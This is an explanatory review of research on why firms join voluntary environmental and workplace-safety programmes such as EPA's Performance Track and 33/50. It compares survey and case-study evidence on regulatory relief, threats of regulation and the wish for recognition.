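# Why firms join voluntary safety and environmental programmes: regulatory incentives versus reputational motives

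## What is a voluntary programme, and what can it offer a firm?

A voluntary programme is a scheme in which a firm chooses to promise action the law does not require. A chemical company might promise to release less of a toxic solvent than its permit allows, or a factory might promise to run a fuller safety system than the rules require. In return, the firm usually gets recognition, such as a certificate, a logo or its name on a list, and sometimes easier treatment from the regulator. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had created more than sixty such schemes by the mid-2000s. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and Jennifer Nash, who studies business and regulation, did much of the research on why firms join, partly with EPA funding. They think these schemes multiplied partly because Congress had almost stopped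 passing environmental statutes, and an agency can usually start a voluntary programme without one.

Nobody has a firm count of voluntary programmes. EPA's inspector general found totals for the agency ranging from 54 to 133, depending on the source. Counting is difficult partly because officials used the term for leaflets, grants, prizes and product labels as well as for schemes with members. Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*, exclude those other activities and keep what they call partnership programmes, in which the agency publishes criteria, an organisation makes a commitment, and the agency gives it something in return. The question of why firms join makes sense only for these programmes, because the others have no members.

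Researchers usually sort voluntary programmes by who writes the terms, as *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) does. In a public voluntary programme, government writes the terms and invites firms to join. In a negotiated agreement, government and firms bargain over the terms. In a unilateral programme, a trade association, a standards body or the firms themselves write the terms, and government has no direct role. The distinction matters because only a government can relax a rule or call off an inspection. A private body can give its members a good reputation, and perhaps the hope that inspectors will think better of them, but little else on the regulatory side.

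### The programmes behind most of the evidence

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety, began the oldest of these programmes, the Voluntary Protection Programs, in 1982. To join, a worksite must run a health and safety management system, commit to continuous improvement and pass an on-site inspection. OSHA then publicly praises the site and takes it off the routine inspection list.

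EPA launched 33/50 in early 1991. The programme was named for its goals of cutting national releases of seventeen toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, measured from 1988. Individual members did not have to meet these targets. A company joined by writing a short letter promising to cut any one of the chemicals by any amount, and EPA sent back a certificate signed by the head of the agency. EPA did not check whether individual companies kept their promises. An evaluation EPA commissioned in 1995 found that up to 40 per cent of companies held certificates even though EPA could not quantify their promises.

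Project XL (for "eXcellence and Leadership") followed in 1995 and was almost the opposite in design. EPA offered to waive particular rules for a single plant or site if the waiver would let it achieve "superior environmental performance". Each waiver required negotiations with federal and state officials and local groups, followed by a special regulation for that site. Some scholars would therefore call Project XL a negotiated agreement, but Coglianese and Nash group it with EPA's other voluntary programmes because it encouraged facilities with strong compliance records to cooperate with regulators and outside groups and to try new ways of improving their environmental performance.

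ISO 14001 is a standard for environmental management systems, published in the 1990s by the International Organization for Standardization, a non-governmental body. Such a system is a set of internal procedures by which managers list the ways their operations affect the environment, set goals, assign responsibility to named people, audit the results and correct any shortfalls. A facility earns a certificate when an outside auditor confirms that its system meets the standard. The standard sets no limit on pollution, so a certified plant may well pollute more than an uncertified one.

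Performance Track, which EPA ran from 2000 to 2009 and called its flagship programme, borrowed from several of these. It enrolled facilities, not whole companies. An applicant needed a working environmental management system (with an independent audit, from 2004), a good compliance record, some past improvements, normally four new commitments beyond the law, and regular contact with its neighbours. Members got recognition, access to senior officials and some modest regulatory relief. Lisa Jackson, whom President Obama put in charge of EPA in 2009, had already described the programme to a newspaper as "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". She closed it within months of taking over.

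### When joining pays

Performance Track is the best example of what a member can gain, because EPA kept adding benefits. The regulatory benefits, which are rewards that a regulator gives only to members, began with low priority for routine inspections. EPA also let members report on some air pollution less often, and let large producers of hazardous waste among them keep it on site for 180 days, in some cases 270, instead of the usual 90.

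The expected savings from this relief were tiny. EPA estimated in 2004 that it would save all members together about $700,000 over three years. Coglianese and Nash convert that to roughly $1,350 per facility per year, though their membership table shows about 300 members at the time, which would make it nearer $800. EPA also could not deliver all of the relief by itself, since the states do most of the day-to-day work of environmental regulation. By September 2006, fifteen states had agreed to make members a low priority for their own inspections, a few of them with conditions.

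A regulatory benefit can be much larger, as it was for the chipmaker Intel under Project XL. An agreement for Intel's plant in Arizona spared the company some 30 to 50 permit reviews a year. Estimates put the savings in the millions of dollars, since delaying a new product by even a few weeks is expensive in chipmaking.

Recognition took more modest forms. EPA issued press releases, wrote to elected officials about new members, gave plants a flag to fly, and persuaded some firms that advise ethical investors to count membership in their ratings. The value of this recognition depends on who sees it. A plant that sells to the public or has anxious neighbours has more use for it than one that sells components to a few other manufacturers.

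A better relationship with the regulator is harder to value, and it isn't written into any rulebook. Members met senior EPA officials at conferences and round tables. Some of their managers reasoned that if a minor breach ever came to light, they could settle it amicably with people who already knew and trusted them. This differs from a promised reduction in inspections, although a manager might well mention the two together. Membership also brings gains inside the firm, such as better employee morale, ideas from other members, and credit with the boss for the manager who won the award.

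These benefits come with paperwork and expense. The paperwork ranged from one paragraph for 33/50 to a 29-page application for Performance Track, which also had more than fifty pages of instructions and required an annual report. Project XL was far more burdensome. A study of eleven early projects, which Coglianese and Nash cite, found that developing a proposal and securing agreement cost a company about $350,000 on average.

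The promised action itself need not be a heavy burden. About two-thirds of the commitments that Performance Track members made concerned things like energy, water and waste, where improvements can also cut the firm's bills. For some plants, then, the net cost of keeping the promise may have been close to zero or even negative.

The last drawback is scrutiny. Performance Track members had to publish their results, which critics could use against them. EPA staff also visited about a tenth of members each year to check on their commitments, so a plant that joined partly to see fewer inspectors could still receive visits from other officials.

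Put together, a firm joins when

R + P + T + M > W + A + S

where R is the regulatory benefit, P the value of public recognition, T the value of a more trusting relationship with the regulator and M the internal gains such as morale; W is the cost of the paperwork, A the cost of the promised action after any savings, and S the cost of closer scrutiny. Each term stands for what managers expect compared with staying out, which may not be what they later get. The inequality is bookkeeping more than theory. It predicts nothing until somebody can say which terms are large, and for whom.

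Suppose two plants each value relief from inspections at $10,000 and each face total costs of $20,000 if they join a voluntary programme. One values recognition at $15,000 and the other at $2,000, and nothing else matters to either. The first plant joins because its gains come to $25,000, while the second stays out because its gains are only $12,000. Their decisions differ only because they value recognition differently, since inspection relief adds the same amount to both plants' gains.

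Without the relief, however, the first plant's gains drop to $15,000, and it stays out too. A benefit that every firm values equally can therefore greatly affect how many firms join without explaining which ones do. When a survey finds that members and non-members rate inspection relief about the same, as Coglianese and Nash found for Performance Track, it shows that relief does not distinguish the firms that join from those that don't. Finding out whether relief helped persuade members to join requires a comparison in which the relief itself varies.

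The work of applying can also affect which plants join. A plant that already has a certified management system has done the most laborious part of a Performance Track application, so it may join without any unusual motive, just because little work remains.

### A reward inside the programme, a threat outside it

The term "regulatory incentives" often covers both benefits and threats. A regulatory benefit is a reward the programme gives its members, such as fewer routine inspections or a faster permit. A regulatory threat is the prospect of enforcement or a new law. This threat exists whether or not the firm joins, but joining might avert, soften or delay it.

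A firm can expect the benefits of membership once it joins, but joining protects it from a threatened law only by making that law less likely to pass. If the law would cost the firm L, and the firm puts the chance of its passing at p if it stays out and q if it joins, then the gain from joining is (p − q) × L. For one firm among thousands, p and q may be practically equal. And if enough other firms join to persuade the government to hold off, the firm that stayed out escapes the law as well. So a firm can fear a new law and still have little reason to join a programme. Enforcement is different because a regulator can go easier on one firm and not on its neighbour.

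In 1998, the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled how the threat of regulation affects what firms do voluntarily. According to Coglianese and Nash, they found that a firm does more as the threat grows. Because this pressure comes from outside the programme, the result would hold even if the programme offered its members no regulatory relief.

33/50 was officially such a programme. EPA declared it "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would get no leniency. But before the launch, the agency had announced plans to regulate most of the seventeen chemicals under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. If firms joined 33/50 because they feared those rules, that is evidence that threats motivate firms, but not that an offer of fewer inspections would. Likewise, indifference to regulatory relief is not evidence that threats would fail, since a plant manager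 who is indifferent to $1,350 a year of relief may be very worried about a new statute.

This distinction is not always clear in practice. Researchers later found that 33/50 members received fewer inspections and enforcement actions than other firms, although EPA had never offered this. A company that joined in 1991 expecting this treatment would have been seeking a regulatory benefit and also, in a sense, trying to escape a threat.

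### Four kinds of evidence

Surveys of managers can reach hundreds of plants and can cover motives for joining, like trust or pride, that leave no trace in public records. But they record only stated motives, and it is more comfortable to cite environmental leadership than a wish for fewer inspections. A manager who has been a member for three years may also have learned to value whatever membership brought, whether or not that was why the firm joined. EPA's own surveys in 2004 and 2006 questioned only members, so they could not show how members differed from other firms. Coglianese and Nash did survey facilities that had never applied, but only 33 per cent of the applicants who received the questionnaire and 21 per cent of the comparison sample answered it.

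Matched case studies examine fewer facilities in more depth. Coglianese, Nash and Jennifer Howard-Grenville paired each of five Performance Track facilities with a similar plant that had never applied, and interviewed the environmental managers at all ten. They matched the plants on industry, number of employees, compliance history and the make-up of the surrounding community. Ten plants is a very small sample, and no match is perfect. Matching also hides the influence of whatever the researchers match on. All ten plants had clean recent records, so the study cannot show whether a bad record pushes a firm towards joining.

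Analysts can study why firms join without relying on what managers choose to say. They take records on a large number of firms, work out which traits go with membership, and infer a revealed motive from those traits. In 33/50, the members tended to be large, to release a lot of toxic chemicals and to sell directly to consumers. But one trait often fits several motives. A large polluter has more to fear from the regulator, and it also has a better-known name to protect. The size of the members also partly reflects the order of the invitations, because EPA wrote first to the 600 companies with the largest releases and only later to smaller ones.

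Studies using any of the three methods usually cover one programme at a time, and within a programme every firm faces much the same offer. As Coglianese and Nash point out, such studies cannot show whether a better offer would have drawn more firms. Answering that question requires comparing programmes, but there are few of them and they differ in several ways at once. EPA gave Project XL members the most and also demanded the most before admitting them, while for 33/50 it gave little and demanded almost nothing. Because reward and entry stringency (how much a programme demands before it admits a member) rise together, it is hard to separate their effects on the size of the membership. Membership counts are also hard to compare, since 33/50 signed up companies and Performance Track signed up single facilities, and one large company could account for dozens of those.

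## What reasons do firms give when they are surveyed?

Jonathan Borck, Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash sent a questionnaire to 3,346 facilities to learn how Performance Track applicants differed from other plants. The recipients were every facility that had applied since the programme opened in 2000, including those EPA had turned down, and a random sample of plants in four industries with many Performance Track members: chemicals, pulp and paper, transportation, and electronics. Coglianese and Nash report that 678 facilities returned completed questionnaires, 153 from the list of applicants and 525 from the random sample.

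The reported response rates were 33 per cent for the applicants and 21 per cent for the random sample, excluding questionnaires that the post office could not deliver. These figures are not quite consistent. If 525 replies were 21 per cent of the questionnaires delivered, and the post office returned 26 per cent of those sent, the random sample alone would have been larger than the whole mailing. Whichever number is wrong, roughly four in five facilities did not answer.

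Some plants in the random sample had also applied to Performance Track. The published tables seem to include these plants among the applicants, since the tables compare up to 182 applicants with up to 496 plants that had never applied, for a total of 678.

### The benefits that applicants valued more

The questionnaire listed eight benefits that a facility might get from Performance Track or another voluntary programme. Managers rated each one on a five-point scale, with higher scores for more important benefits.

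| Possible benefit | Applicants | Never applied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition as a top performer | 4.19 | 3.58 | +0.61 |
| Better employee morale | 3.50 | 3.00 | +0.50 |
| A single point of contact with the regulator | 3.58 | 3.45 | +0.13 |
| Flexibility in managing environmental issues | 3.86 | 3.77 | +0.09 |
| Exemption from inspections | 3.23 | 3.22 | +0.01 |
| Help if a compliance problem arises | 3.88 | 3.96 | −0.08 |
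| Less frequent reporting | 3.42 | 3.51 | −0.09 |
| Faster permit approval | 3.70 | 3.80 | −0.10 |

Apart from recognition and morale, only a regulator can give the benefits on the list. The average ratings of these six benefits differ by at most 0.13 points between applicants and plants that never applied, and the plants that never applied gave the higher average on three of them. Gaps this small could easily be chance. The published test results imply a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points either way, so if applicants had cared much more about inspection relief than other plants did, the difference would probably have shown up.

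The average score of 3.2 for exemption from inspections is just above the midpoint of the scale, so managers saw some value in it, both at plants that applied and at plants that did not. The exemption may have helped to persuade the applicants, but it cannot explain which plants applied, because both groups valued it equally.

Applicants rated exemption from inspections lowest of the eight, below even morale. The regulatory benefit they rated highest was help if a compliance problem arises, and plants that had never applied rated this highest of all. A routine inspection takes perhaps a day or two of somebody's time at a well-run plant. A dispute over a violation can be a far greater burden, so it makes sense that managers care more about how the regulator would treat them when something goes wrong.

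Both groups also rated faster permits highly, but Performance Track offered them mainly for renewals of water-discharge permits. Managers were rating what a voluntary programme might offer, which could be much more than Performance Track did, so a manager could give faster permits a 5 and keep the plant out of Performance Track without contradiction.

The recognition gap is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The morale gap is less certain. Coglianese and Nash report a p-value of 0.032 for it, which means that if the two groups had the same average, a gap at least this big would occur about 3 per cent of the time. But a half-point gap between 180 applicants and 483 other plants should give a much smaller p-value, whatever the spread of answers on a five-point scale. One of the published numbers is probably a misprint, and a true gap nearer 0.2 points would fit the p-value better.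 A single result at the 3 per cent level is also weak evidence when researchers test eight benefits at once.

### Costs, scrutiny and the boss

Applicants and other plants differed far more consistently on the drawbacks. Managers rated six drawbacks on a similar scale, and applicants scored all six lower than other plants did.

| Possible cost | Applicants | Never applied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
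| Government scrutinises more closely | 2.55 | 3.24 | −0.69 |
| Information becomes available to others | 2.61 | 3.12 | −0.51 |
| Benefits do not outweigh costs | 3.27 | 3.78 | −0.51 |
| Top management has other priorities | 2.85 | 3.34 | −0.49 |
| Paperwork takes time | 3.02 | 3.44 | −0.42 |
| Takes time away from other work | 3.09 | 3.49 | −0.40 |

The widest gap in either table is over government scrutiny. Applicants didn't want relief from inspectors any more than other plants did, but they were less worried about being scrutinised. This may be because they had less to worry about. EPA admitted only plants with good compliance records, and applicants reported slightly fewer kinds of permits and legal obligations than the others (3.2 against 3.6, out of a possible five).

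Managers who liked Performance Track may also have given every drawback a low score without weighing each one. Such goodwill can't explain the recognition gap, because managers who simply liked the programme would have rated its regulatory benefits higher too, and applicants did not. We can't rule it out for the drawbacks, because all six scores move in the same direction. Even so, applicants were not blindly enthusiastic, since the drawback they scored highest was that the benefits do not outweigh the costs.

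Support from senior management matters at least as much as anything in the two tables. Applicants rated top-level management support for voluntary programmes at 4.6, against 3.7 for plants that had never applied. They also reported somewhat more staff relative to other facilities (2.9 against 2.5) and more influence from corporate headquarters (4.14 against 3.86). The interviews with matched pairs of plants in *Constructing the License to Operate* are consistent with this. A plant manager whose superiors like such schemes can get the staff time to apply, and probably some credit for getting in. But this support is not really a motive, because it doesn't explain why the superiors wanted to join.

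Applicants rated the importance of government recognition at 3.8, against 3.0 for other firms, and they asked community and environmental groups for their opinions more often (3.1 against 2.3). They also reported that environmental advocacy groups had more influence on their environmental management, though still not very much (2.91 against 2.55). Customers had about the same influence on both groups of firms (3.78 and 3.72). If applicants had joined mainly to please their customers, we would expect them to report more customer pressure than other firms did.

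Applicants in the survey also did not appear to feel more threatened by new rules than plants that had never applied. About 63 per cent of applicants knew of a proposed environmental regulation that would affect them, against 61 per cent of the other plants, and the two groups thought strict regulation about equally likely (3.5 and 3.6). Government agencies were the strongest influence on environmental management in both groups, but slightly stronger among plants that had never applied (4.40 against 4.20). This is only weak evidence against the threat explanation, because joining gives a single plant little protection from a new law.

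These are all simple comparisons of averages, and the two groups differ in other ways. The random sample came from four industries, while any sort of facility could apply to Performance Track. When the programme closed, its members included 37 Postal Service sites and 28 sites belonging to a company that runs resorts. This may be why 23 per cent of applicants sold only to consumers, compared with 10 per cent of the comparison plants. Applicants were also larger, with a median of 450 full-time employees compared with about 250. Their apparent interest in recognition may therefore come partly from being larger and better known to the public.

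### EPA's questions to its own members

EPA ran its own surveys of members in 2004 and 2006 and treated them as a measure of customer satisfaction. According to EPA's *Information Collection Request*, the agency planned to put the questionnaire online for a month every two years and send passwords to all current members. EPA reported that more than 71 per cent of members answered the second survey, a much higher response rate than Borck and his colleagues got.

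In 2004, members gave a "collaborative/amicable relationship" with EPA and the states as their most important reason for joining and staying (Borck, Coglianese and Nash, 2008, *Evaluating the Social Effects of Environmental Leadership Programs*). In 2006, most respondents said that membership had improved their relationship with EPA and helped to build a culture of continuous environmental improvement. The same year, members ranked the programme's regulatory incentives as the least important of twelve possible motives for joining.

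Coglianese and Nash take that last result to mean that the relief was insignificant to many businesses. This seems right for the relief that members were getting, which was worth very little money. Some members were also ranking benefits that were unavailable in their state. By September 2006, sixteen states had agreed to let members store hazardous waste for longer, and 37 states and the District of Columbia supported the relief on air pollution permits. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) found that members lacked access to some of the promised benefits, but still described low priority for inspections as a key incentive of the programme. The ranking therefore does not show whether members placed the incentives last because they had no interest in relief or because EPA had delivered so little of it.

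Surveying only current members makes it harder to tell why firms joined. About 783 facilities joined Performance Track over its lifetime, and 547 belonged when it closed, so nearly a third had left by then. A plant that joined for regulatory relief and was disappointed would be among the most likely to leave. EPA's survey would then miss it, and the remaining respondents would be those that cared about other things.

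The 2004 result also does not show that members valued a good relationship with the regulator more than other plants did, and the closest items in the survey by Borck and his colleagues suggest that they may not have. Applicants and other plants placed almost the same importance on having a single point of contact with the regulator and on getting help with a compliance problem. Nearly every regulated plant may want to be on good terms with EPA. If so, this motive would help explain why the programme had members, but it would explain little about which plants joined.

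Wanting an amicable relationship with regulators may also be self-interested. Two managers might tick the same survey box, one because they find hostile officials unpleasant to deal with and the other because they expect a friendly official to be lenient after a spill.

### When the question is about pressure

Magali Delmas and Michael Toffel asked why plants adopt environmental management practices in general, including joining voluntary programmes. In the autumn of 2003 they sent a questionnaire to 3,160 facilities in eight heavily polluting American industries, from oil refining to car-making, and 536 replied. Delmas and Aigner report in *Environmental Management Strategies and Corporate Performance* that 89 per cent of respondents called improving regulatory compliance an important or very important motive, a higher share than for any other motive.

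A plant that adopts a management system to avoid breaking the law is responding to the threat of enforcement rather than seeking a reward from the regulator. This motive is therefore consistent with the Performance Track surveys, in which regulatory benefits rated so poorly. Similarly, when Borck and his colleagues asked about influence, government agencies came top in both of their groups. Managers in these surveys took the regulator very seriously but were lukewarm about the particular benefits a voluntary programme offered.

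Other motives varied by industry. In chemicals, 55 per cent of respondents cited customer loyalty as important, and among electric utilities 80 per cent cited a wish to influence pending legislation. The utilities' answer is the clearest admission in any of these surveys that firms act voluntarily with a future law in mind. Both figures were far higher than in other industries, so an average across industries can hide large differences. It may also hide differences between large and small firms. *Moving Beyond Profit*, a review of research on why businesses manage their environmental effects, notes that the findings on competitive advantage apply more to large firms, because small and medium-sized ones see less opportunity in it.

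Delmas and Toffel then looked at which kinds of pressure went with which kinds of programme. They asked managers how strongly various outsiders influenced their facility to improve, and the answers fell into two clusters. Managers who reported strong influence from customers tended to report it from suppliers and competitors too, which Delmas and Toffel called market pressure. Influence from the local community, environmental organisations, regulators and the media also went together, and they called this non-market pressure.

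Facilities more receptive to market pressure were more likely to adopt ISO 14001, the private standard for environmental management. Those more receptive to non-market pressure were more likely to join government programmes and less likely to adopt ISO 14001. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for differences between industries. This suggests that firms choose a programme partly for its audience, since a certificate that foreign buyers recognise does little to reassure neighbours, and recognition from the EPA may matter little to a purchasing department.

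Non-market pressure combines the influence of regulators with that of neighbours, campaigners and journalists, so a plant that joins a government programme to placate inspectors counts the same as one that joins to impress the local newspaper. Borck and his colleagues kept these groups separate in their survey. Applicants to Performance Track reported more influence from environmental groups than other plants did, and less from government agencies. If the same is true of the plants that Delmas and Toffel surveyed, then neighbours and campaigners explain the link between non-market pressure and joining government programmes more than regulators do. That's only a guess, since the two surveys covered different plants and asked about different programmes.

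### How far to trust the answers

Borck, Coglianese and Nash point out that asking managers is the most direct way to learn about something like trust, but they caution that the range of options on a survey form can sway the answers and that respondents may answer strategically to get a result they want. EPA used its member survey partly to find out what members would like improved, so a manager who hoped for more regulatory relief had some reason to say that the existing relief was not good enough.

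A more obvious worry is that firms give flattering answers, and the Performance Track survey contains a sign of this. Applicants rated their environmental performance relative to other facilities at 4.6 out of 5 on average, and plants that had never applied rated theirs at 4.2, so both groups seem to have considered themselves well above average. Managers who rate their performance this generously may describe their motives just as generously, and "recognition as a top performer" is a flattering motive to report because it implies that one is a top performer. Coglianese and Nash could not show that members did outperform similar plants. Applicants reported going beyond legal requirements in more areas than non-applicants (4.7 of nine, against 3.4), but this was also self-reported. Good reasons for joining also don't guarantee good conduct afterwards. Delmas and Keller (2005), who studied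 EPA's WasteWise programme, noted that researchers had rarely examined whether firms' motives for joining were linked to free-riding, or taking the benefits without doing the promised work.

Self-flattering answers probably don't explain the whole gap between applicants' and non-applicants' scores for recognition. Respondents at plants that never applied had the same temptation to sound public-spirited, yet they gave recognition a much lower, though still respectable, score. Flattery could produce the gap only if applicants were more prone to it. That is possible if programmes like this attract people who enjoy presenting their plant well, but then the bias would be nearly the same thing as wanting recognition.

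Hindsight is harder to rule out. Borck and his colleagues surveyed facilities up to several years after they had applied, when members had received much recognition and very little regulatory relief. If managers learn to value what they get, members would rate recognition highly and regulatory relief no higher than outsiders do, which is the pattern in the benefits table. The only clean way to rule this out is to ask managers before they apply and then see who does, and none of these surveys did that.

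Innes and Sam (2008) studied 33/50 using records of what firms and regulators did, rather than managers' explanations, and found evidence that firms joined partly because they expected regulators to go easier on them. Perhaps managers play down this motive when surveyed. But 33/50 and Performance Track also attracted different members. Many 33/50 members were large polluters with a lot to gain from more lenient regulators, whereas plants needed a clean record to join Performance Track and so had less reason to worry about inspections.

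The low response rates matter most if the plants that answered differ in motive from those that didn't. Delmas and Toffel found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in number of employees, toxic emissions or the estimated harm from those emissions, and managers who replied only after a reminder answered much like those who replied at once. Borck and his colleagues ran several tests and found that their respondents did not differ substantially from what was known about their industries. These checks are reassuring, but records of size and pollution can't show the motives of managers who didn't reply. Filling in a questionnaire is itself a small voluntary act of outreach, so the plants that never applied but did reply are probably more outgoing than those that did neither. If so, the real gap in wanting recognition is wider than 0.61 points.

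Coglianese and Nash call the first group "Performance Track facilities", but it includes plants that EPA rejected. Including them is useful for finding out why firms try to join, because they wanted to get in as much as the accepted plants did. But the scores describe applicants and should not be quoted as the views of members, which may differ because EPA tended to accept applicants with better environmental records.

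These questionnaires also all went to American facilities between 2003 and 2006. A plant's interest in inspection relief presumably depends on how often inspectors come and how they behave, which varies a good deal between countries and over time.

The last difficulty is that the item that separates applicants most clearly in the benefits table, recognition as a top performer, does not name an audience. A manager might have been thinking of customers, neighbours, EPA or the head office. Coglianese and Nash, in *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, conclude that members stood out mainly for how much they wanted recognition from government and how readily they approached outsiders. The separate question about government supports their first point. But a firm may want government praise to show to the public, in which case the motive is reputational and EPA is just a credible source.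 Or it may care mainly about EPA's goodwill, because it expects to need it later. *Sponsorship matters* examines the related question of whether managers connect the value of a programme's name, given its sponsor, with what their most important outside audiences prefer. The Performance Track questionnaire did not ask what managers meant to do with the recognition, so a high score could reflect either a reputational motive or a wish for a better relationship with the regulator.

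## How do firms that join differ from similar firms that stay out?

A long interview might show what a manager intends to do with recognition, which a questionnaire score cannot. For *Constructing the License to Operate*, Howard-Grenville, Nash and Coglianese interviewed ten environmental managers for an hour or two each. The managers worked at matched pairs of plants, in which one plant was a member of Performance Track and the other had never applied. Because the paired plants were so similar, any remaining difference between them might explain why only one had joined.

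### Making the pairs

In a region with 39 Performance Track members, the researchers looked only at the eighteen that had joined at the start. They dropped plants that did not have to report to the Toxics Release Inventory, the public record they used to compare pollution, and every plant owned by Johnson & Johnson, because the company had announced that all its facilities would join. By their original account, they then kept every remaining member for which they could find a suitable partner, but Coglianese and Nash later wrote that they had picked the five members at random. Either way, nothing suggests that they chose plants to fit a theory.

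Each partner was in the same line of business and the same region. In the table, the member's figure comes first.

| Member (pseudonym) | Employees | Annual sales ($ million) | Air permit | Recent inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aero Inc. | 500 / 700 | 75 / 60 | No / Yes | No / No |
| Chem Co. | 750 / 620 | 858 / 200 | No / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| Glue Co. | 63 / 100 | 33 / 33 | Yes / Yes | No / Yes |
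| Rubber Inc. | 900 / 700 | 50 / 50 | Yes / Yes | Yes / No |
| Tech Co. | 6,000 / 8,000 | 1,000 / 5,000 | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |

Some of these matches are rough. Tech Co.'s partner had five times its sales, and Chem Co. had more than four times its partner's sales. The most awkward difference, which the table leaves out, is that all five members held ISO 14001 certificates but only one of the partners did, so joining took the members much less work. The manager of one certified plant said that it had taken only a few hours. Certification can't be the whole explanation, though, because three non-members also had management systems certified by an outside body, one of them to ISO 14001, and none of the three applied.

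Three of the five members had been inspected in 2003 or 2004, even though EPA advertised low priority for routine inspections as a benefit of joining. Three of the non-members had also been inspected recently. This doesn't mean membership had no effect on inspections, because the researchers tried to match members and non-members on recent inspections. EPA's promise also didn't bind state inspectors. Still, if any of the three inspected members had joined mainly to avoid inspections, they didn't get that benefit.

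The non-members had at least as much to gain from regulatory relief as the members. All five non-members needed air permits and produced large quantities of hazardous waste, whereas only three members had air permits and four produced large quantities of waste. Much of the relief had only been promised when these members joined in 2000. Even so, it would be odd for the plants with more to gain to stay out if relief were the main attraction.

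### Similar pressures from outside

In interviews in 2003 and 2004, the researchers asked what had changed in the plant's environmental management, which arguments persuaded decision-makers, and what the manager thought of voluntary programmes. Unless the manager brought up Performance Track, they did not mention it until late in the conversation, so that managers would not treat the interview as being about the programme.

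All three researchers read the transcripts and drew up a list of themes, such as customer demands and support from senior management. A research assistant who did not know which plants were members then went through the transcripts in random order and marked where each theme came up. This only partly guards against the assistant seeing what they expect to see, because managers had usually discussed voluntary programmes by the end of the interview, so the assistant could probably often guess which plants were members. The assistant also settled the final list of themes with the researchers, who knew which plants had joined.

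Managers in both groups took it for granted that they had to comply with the law, but both complained about the details of the rules. One member had to file the same paperwork within 35 days under federal law and within 30 days under state law. Few managers in either group said much about economic pressure. A typical answer to whether customers cared about the plant's environmental management was that some did and some didn't. Nearly all the managers thought good relations with the local community were important. One non-member's staff went before the town council whenever an environmental problem came up.

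The groups did differ in how they talked about regulators. More members described a trusting and flexible relationship, while several non-members had little faith in the regulatory system. One said, "EPA wants a partnership. I'm looking for a cop." He wanted the agency to shut him down if he broke his permit and otherwise leave him alone. Since the two groups faced similar rules and had similar compliance records, the researchers attributed this difference to the managers' attitudes rather than to how regulators had treated them.

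### Bosses, identity and showing off

Managers at member plants reported much more support from their superiors than managers at non-member plants did, which agrees with the survey of applicants. One said his boss had backed him when he suggested joining, another had heard about the idea from someone at corporate headquarters, and a third said the plant hadn't needed its parent company's permission. One manager at a non-member plant said his site generally acted together with the rest of the company, and another said such decisions belonged to the company's worldwide environment, health and safety office. The local managers at these two plants may not have made the decision to stay out.

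Support from their superiors also seems to have affected how managers saw the costs. Members' managers described joining as easy, while those at the other plants talked about the time it would take. "You just can't do everything," one said. Several of them worried most about satisfying auditors, and a voluntary programme was a distraction from that. A manager who would get no credit from his superiors for joining could reasonably think the paperwork was not worth it.

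Johnson & Johnson, which the study left out, is the clearest evidence that superiors matter. It had about forty plants in the programme from the start because its headquarters wanted them there, so there is little to learn from asking why each plant joined.

*Institutional Pressures and Environmental Strategies* (Toffel, 2005) proposes that companies' strategies differ partly because they divide power differently among their corporate departments. This could help explain why headquarters encouraged one plant to join and held another back. The interviews are consistent with this idea but don't test it, because the researchers spoke to managers at the plants and not to anyone at headquarters.

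The second difference was what managers thought their plant stood for. Managers at member plants tended to describe environmental excellence as part of the plant's character, and one spoke of a "mindset of excellence" that predated the current owner. Managers at the other plants spoke of obeying the law, avoiding accidents and doing what made business sense. One said his company would much rather be known for doing good than for doing harm, but it still avoided most voluntary programmes.

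Some of the members' talk about identity reflected an ordinary reputational motive rather than ideals. One member admitted that the plant had a "tainted past" and had been working on its public image, and that Performance Track looked like another good way to promote itself. But a bad history does not determine whether a plant joins. In another pair the researchers describe, or perhaps the same one, both plants had a record of serious pollution problems and only one joined.

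The third difference was how eager managers were to show outsiders what the plant was doing. The researchers first called this organisational self-monitoring, after the psychologist Mark Snyder's work on individuals. Snyder's high self-monitors pay close attention to what an audience expects and adapt to it, while low self-monitors may understand the expectations equally well but care less about meeting them. Coglianese and Nash later called the trait organisational extroversion.

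One manager at a member plant described all such programmes as "advertising". Another thought that EPA's stamp of approval had greatly improved morale in the plant and its standing in the local community. A third said his plant had built up "positive karma" with regulators, and that he now felt able to suggest other ways of meeting their requirements. These managers wanted recognition both to show to the public and to improve relations with the regulator, and the survey could not distinguish between these two uses. The third manager's reason is also partly regulatory, since being able to propose its own way of meeting a rule is of practical value to a plant.

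Non-members' managers often found such displays rather silly. One said his company's commitment to the environment had once been like brushing its teeth, which it did every day without talking about it. Now it had a written procedure for brushing and made a note each time. Others said that what mattered was having fewer spills and injuries, whether or not anybody noticed.

The researchers also saw the difference when they tried to arrange the interviews. After an introductory letter, one telephone call was enough at every member plant, but three of the five non-members took four or more calls. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on how managers described themselves. But the sample is tiny, and even if membership made no difference, the three plants that were hardest to reach would all be non-members about one time in twelve.

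### Pulp mills and the social licence

In *Social License and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2004) studied why some pulp and paper manufacturers did more than the law required. They described a firm's licence to operate as having legal, economic and social parts. Regulators set the terms of the legal licence, and customers and investors set those of the economic one. The social licence depends on what neighbours, campaigners and the wider public will tolerate, whatever the law requires, and a mill can suffer for breaking its terms even though nobody formally issues it.

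Gunningham and colleagues concluded that the interplay of social pressure and economic constraints explained the companies' behaviour better than the threat of punishment or a sense of duty to obey the law, neither of which could fully explain it. Social pressure can push a company to do more than the law requires even where that isn't profitable, but only as far as the company can afford. In a 2003 book, the same three researchers also argued that a firm's environmental performance depends on its management style, roughly its managers' attitudes and habits in dealing with environmental problems.

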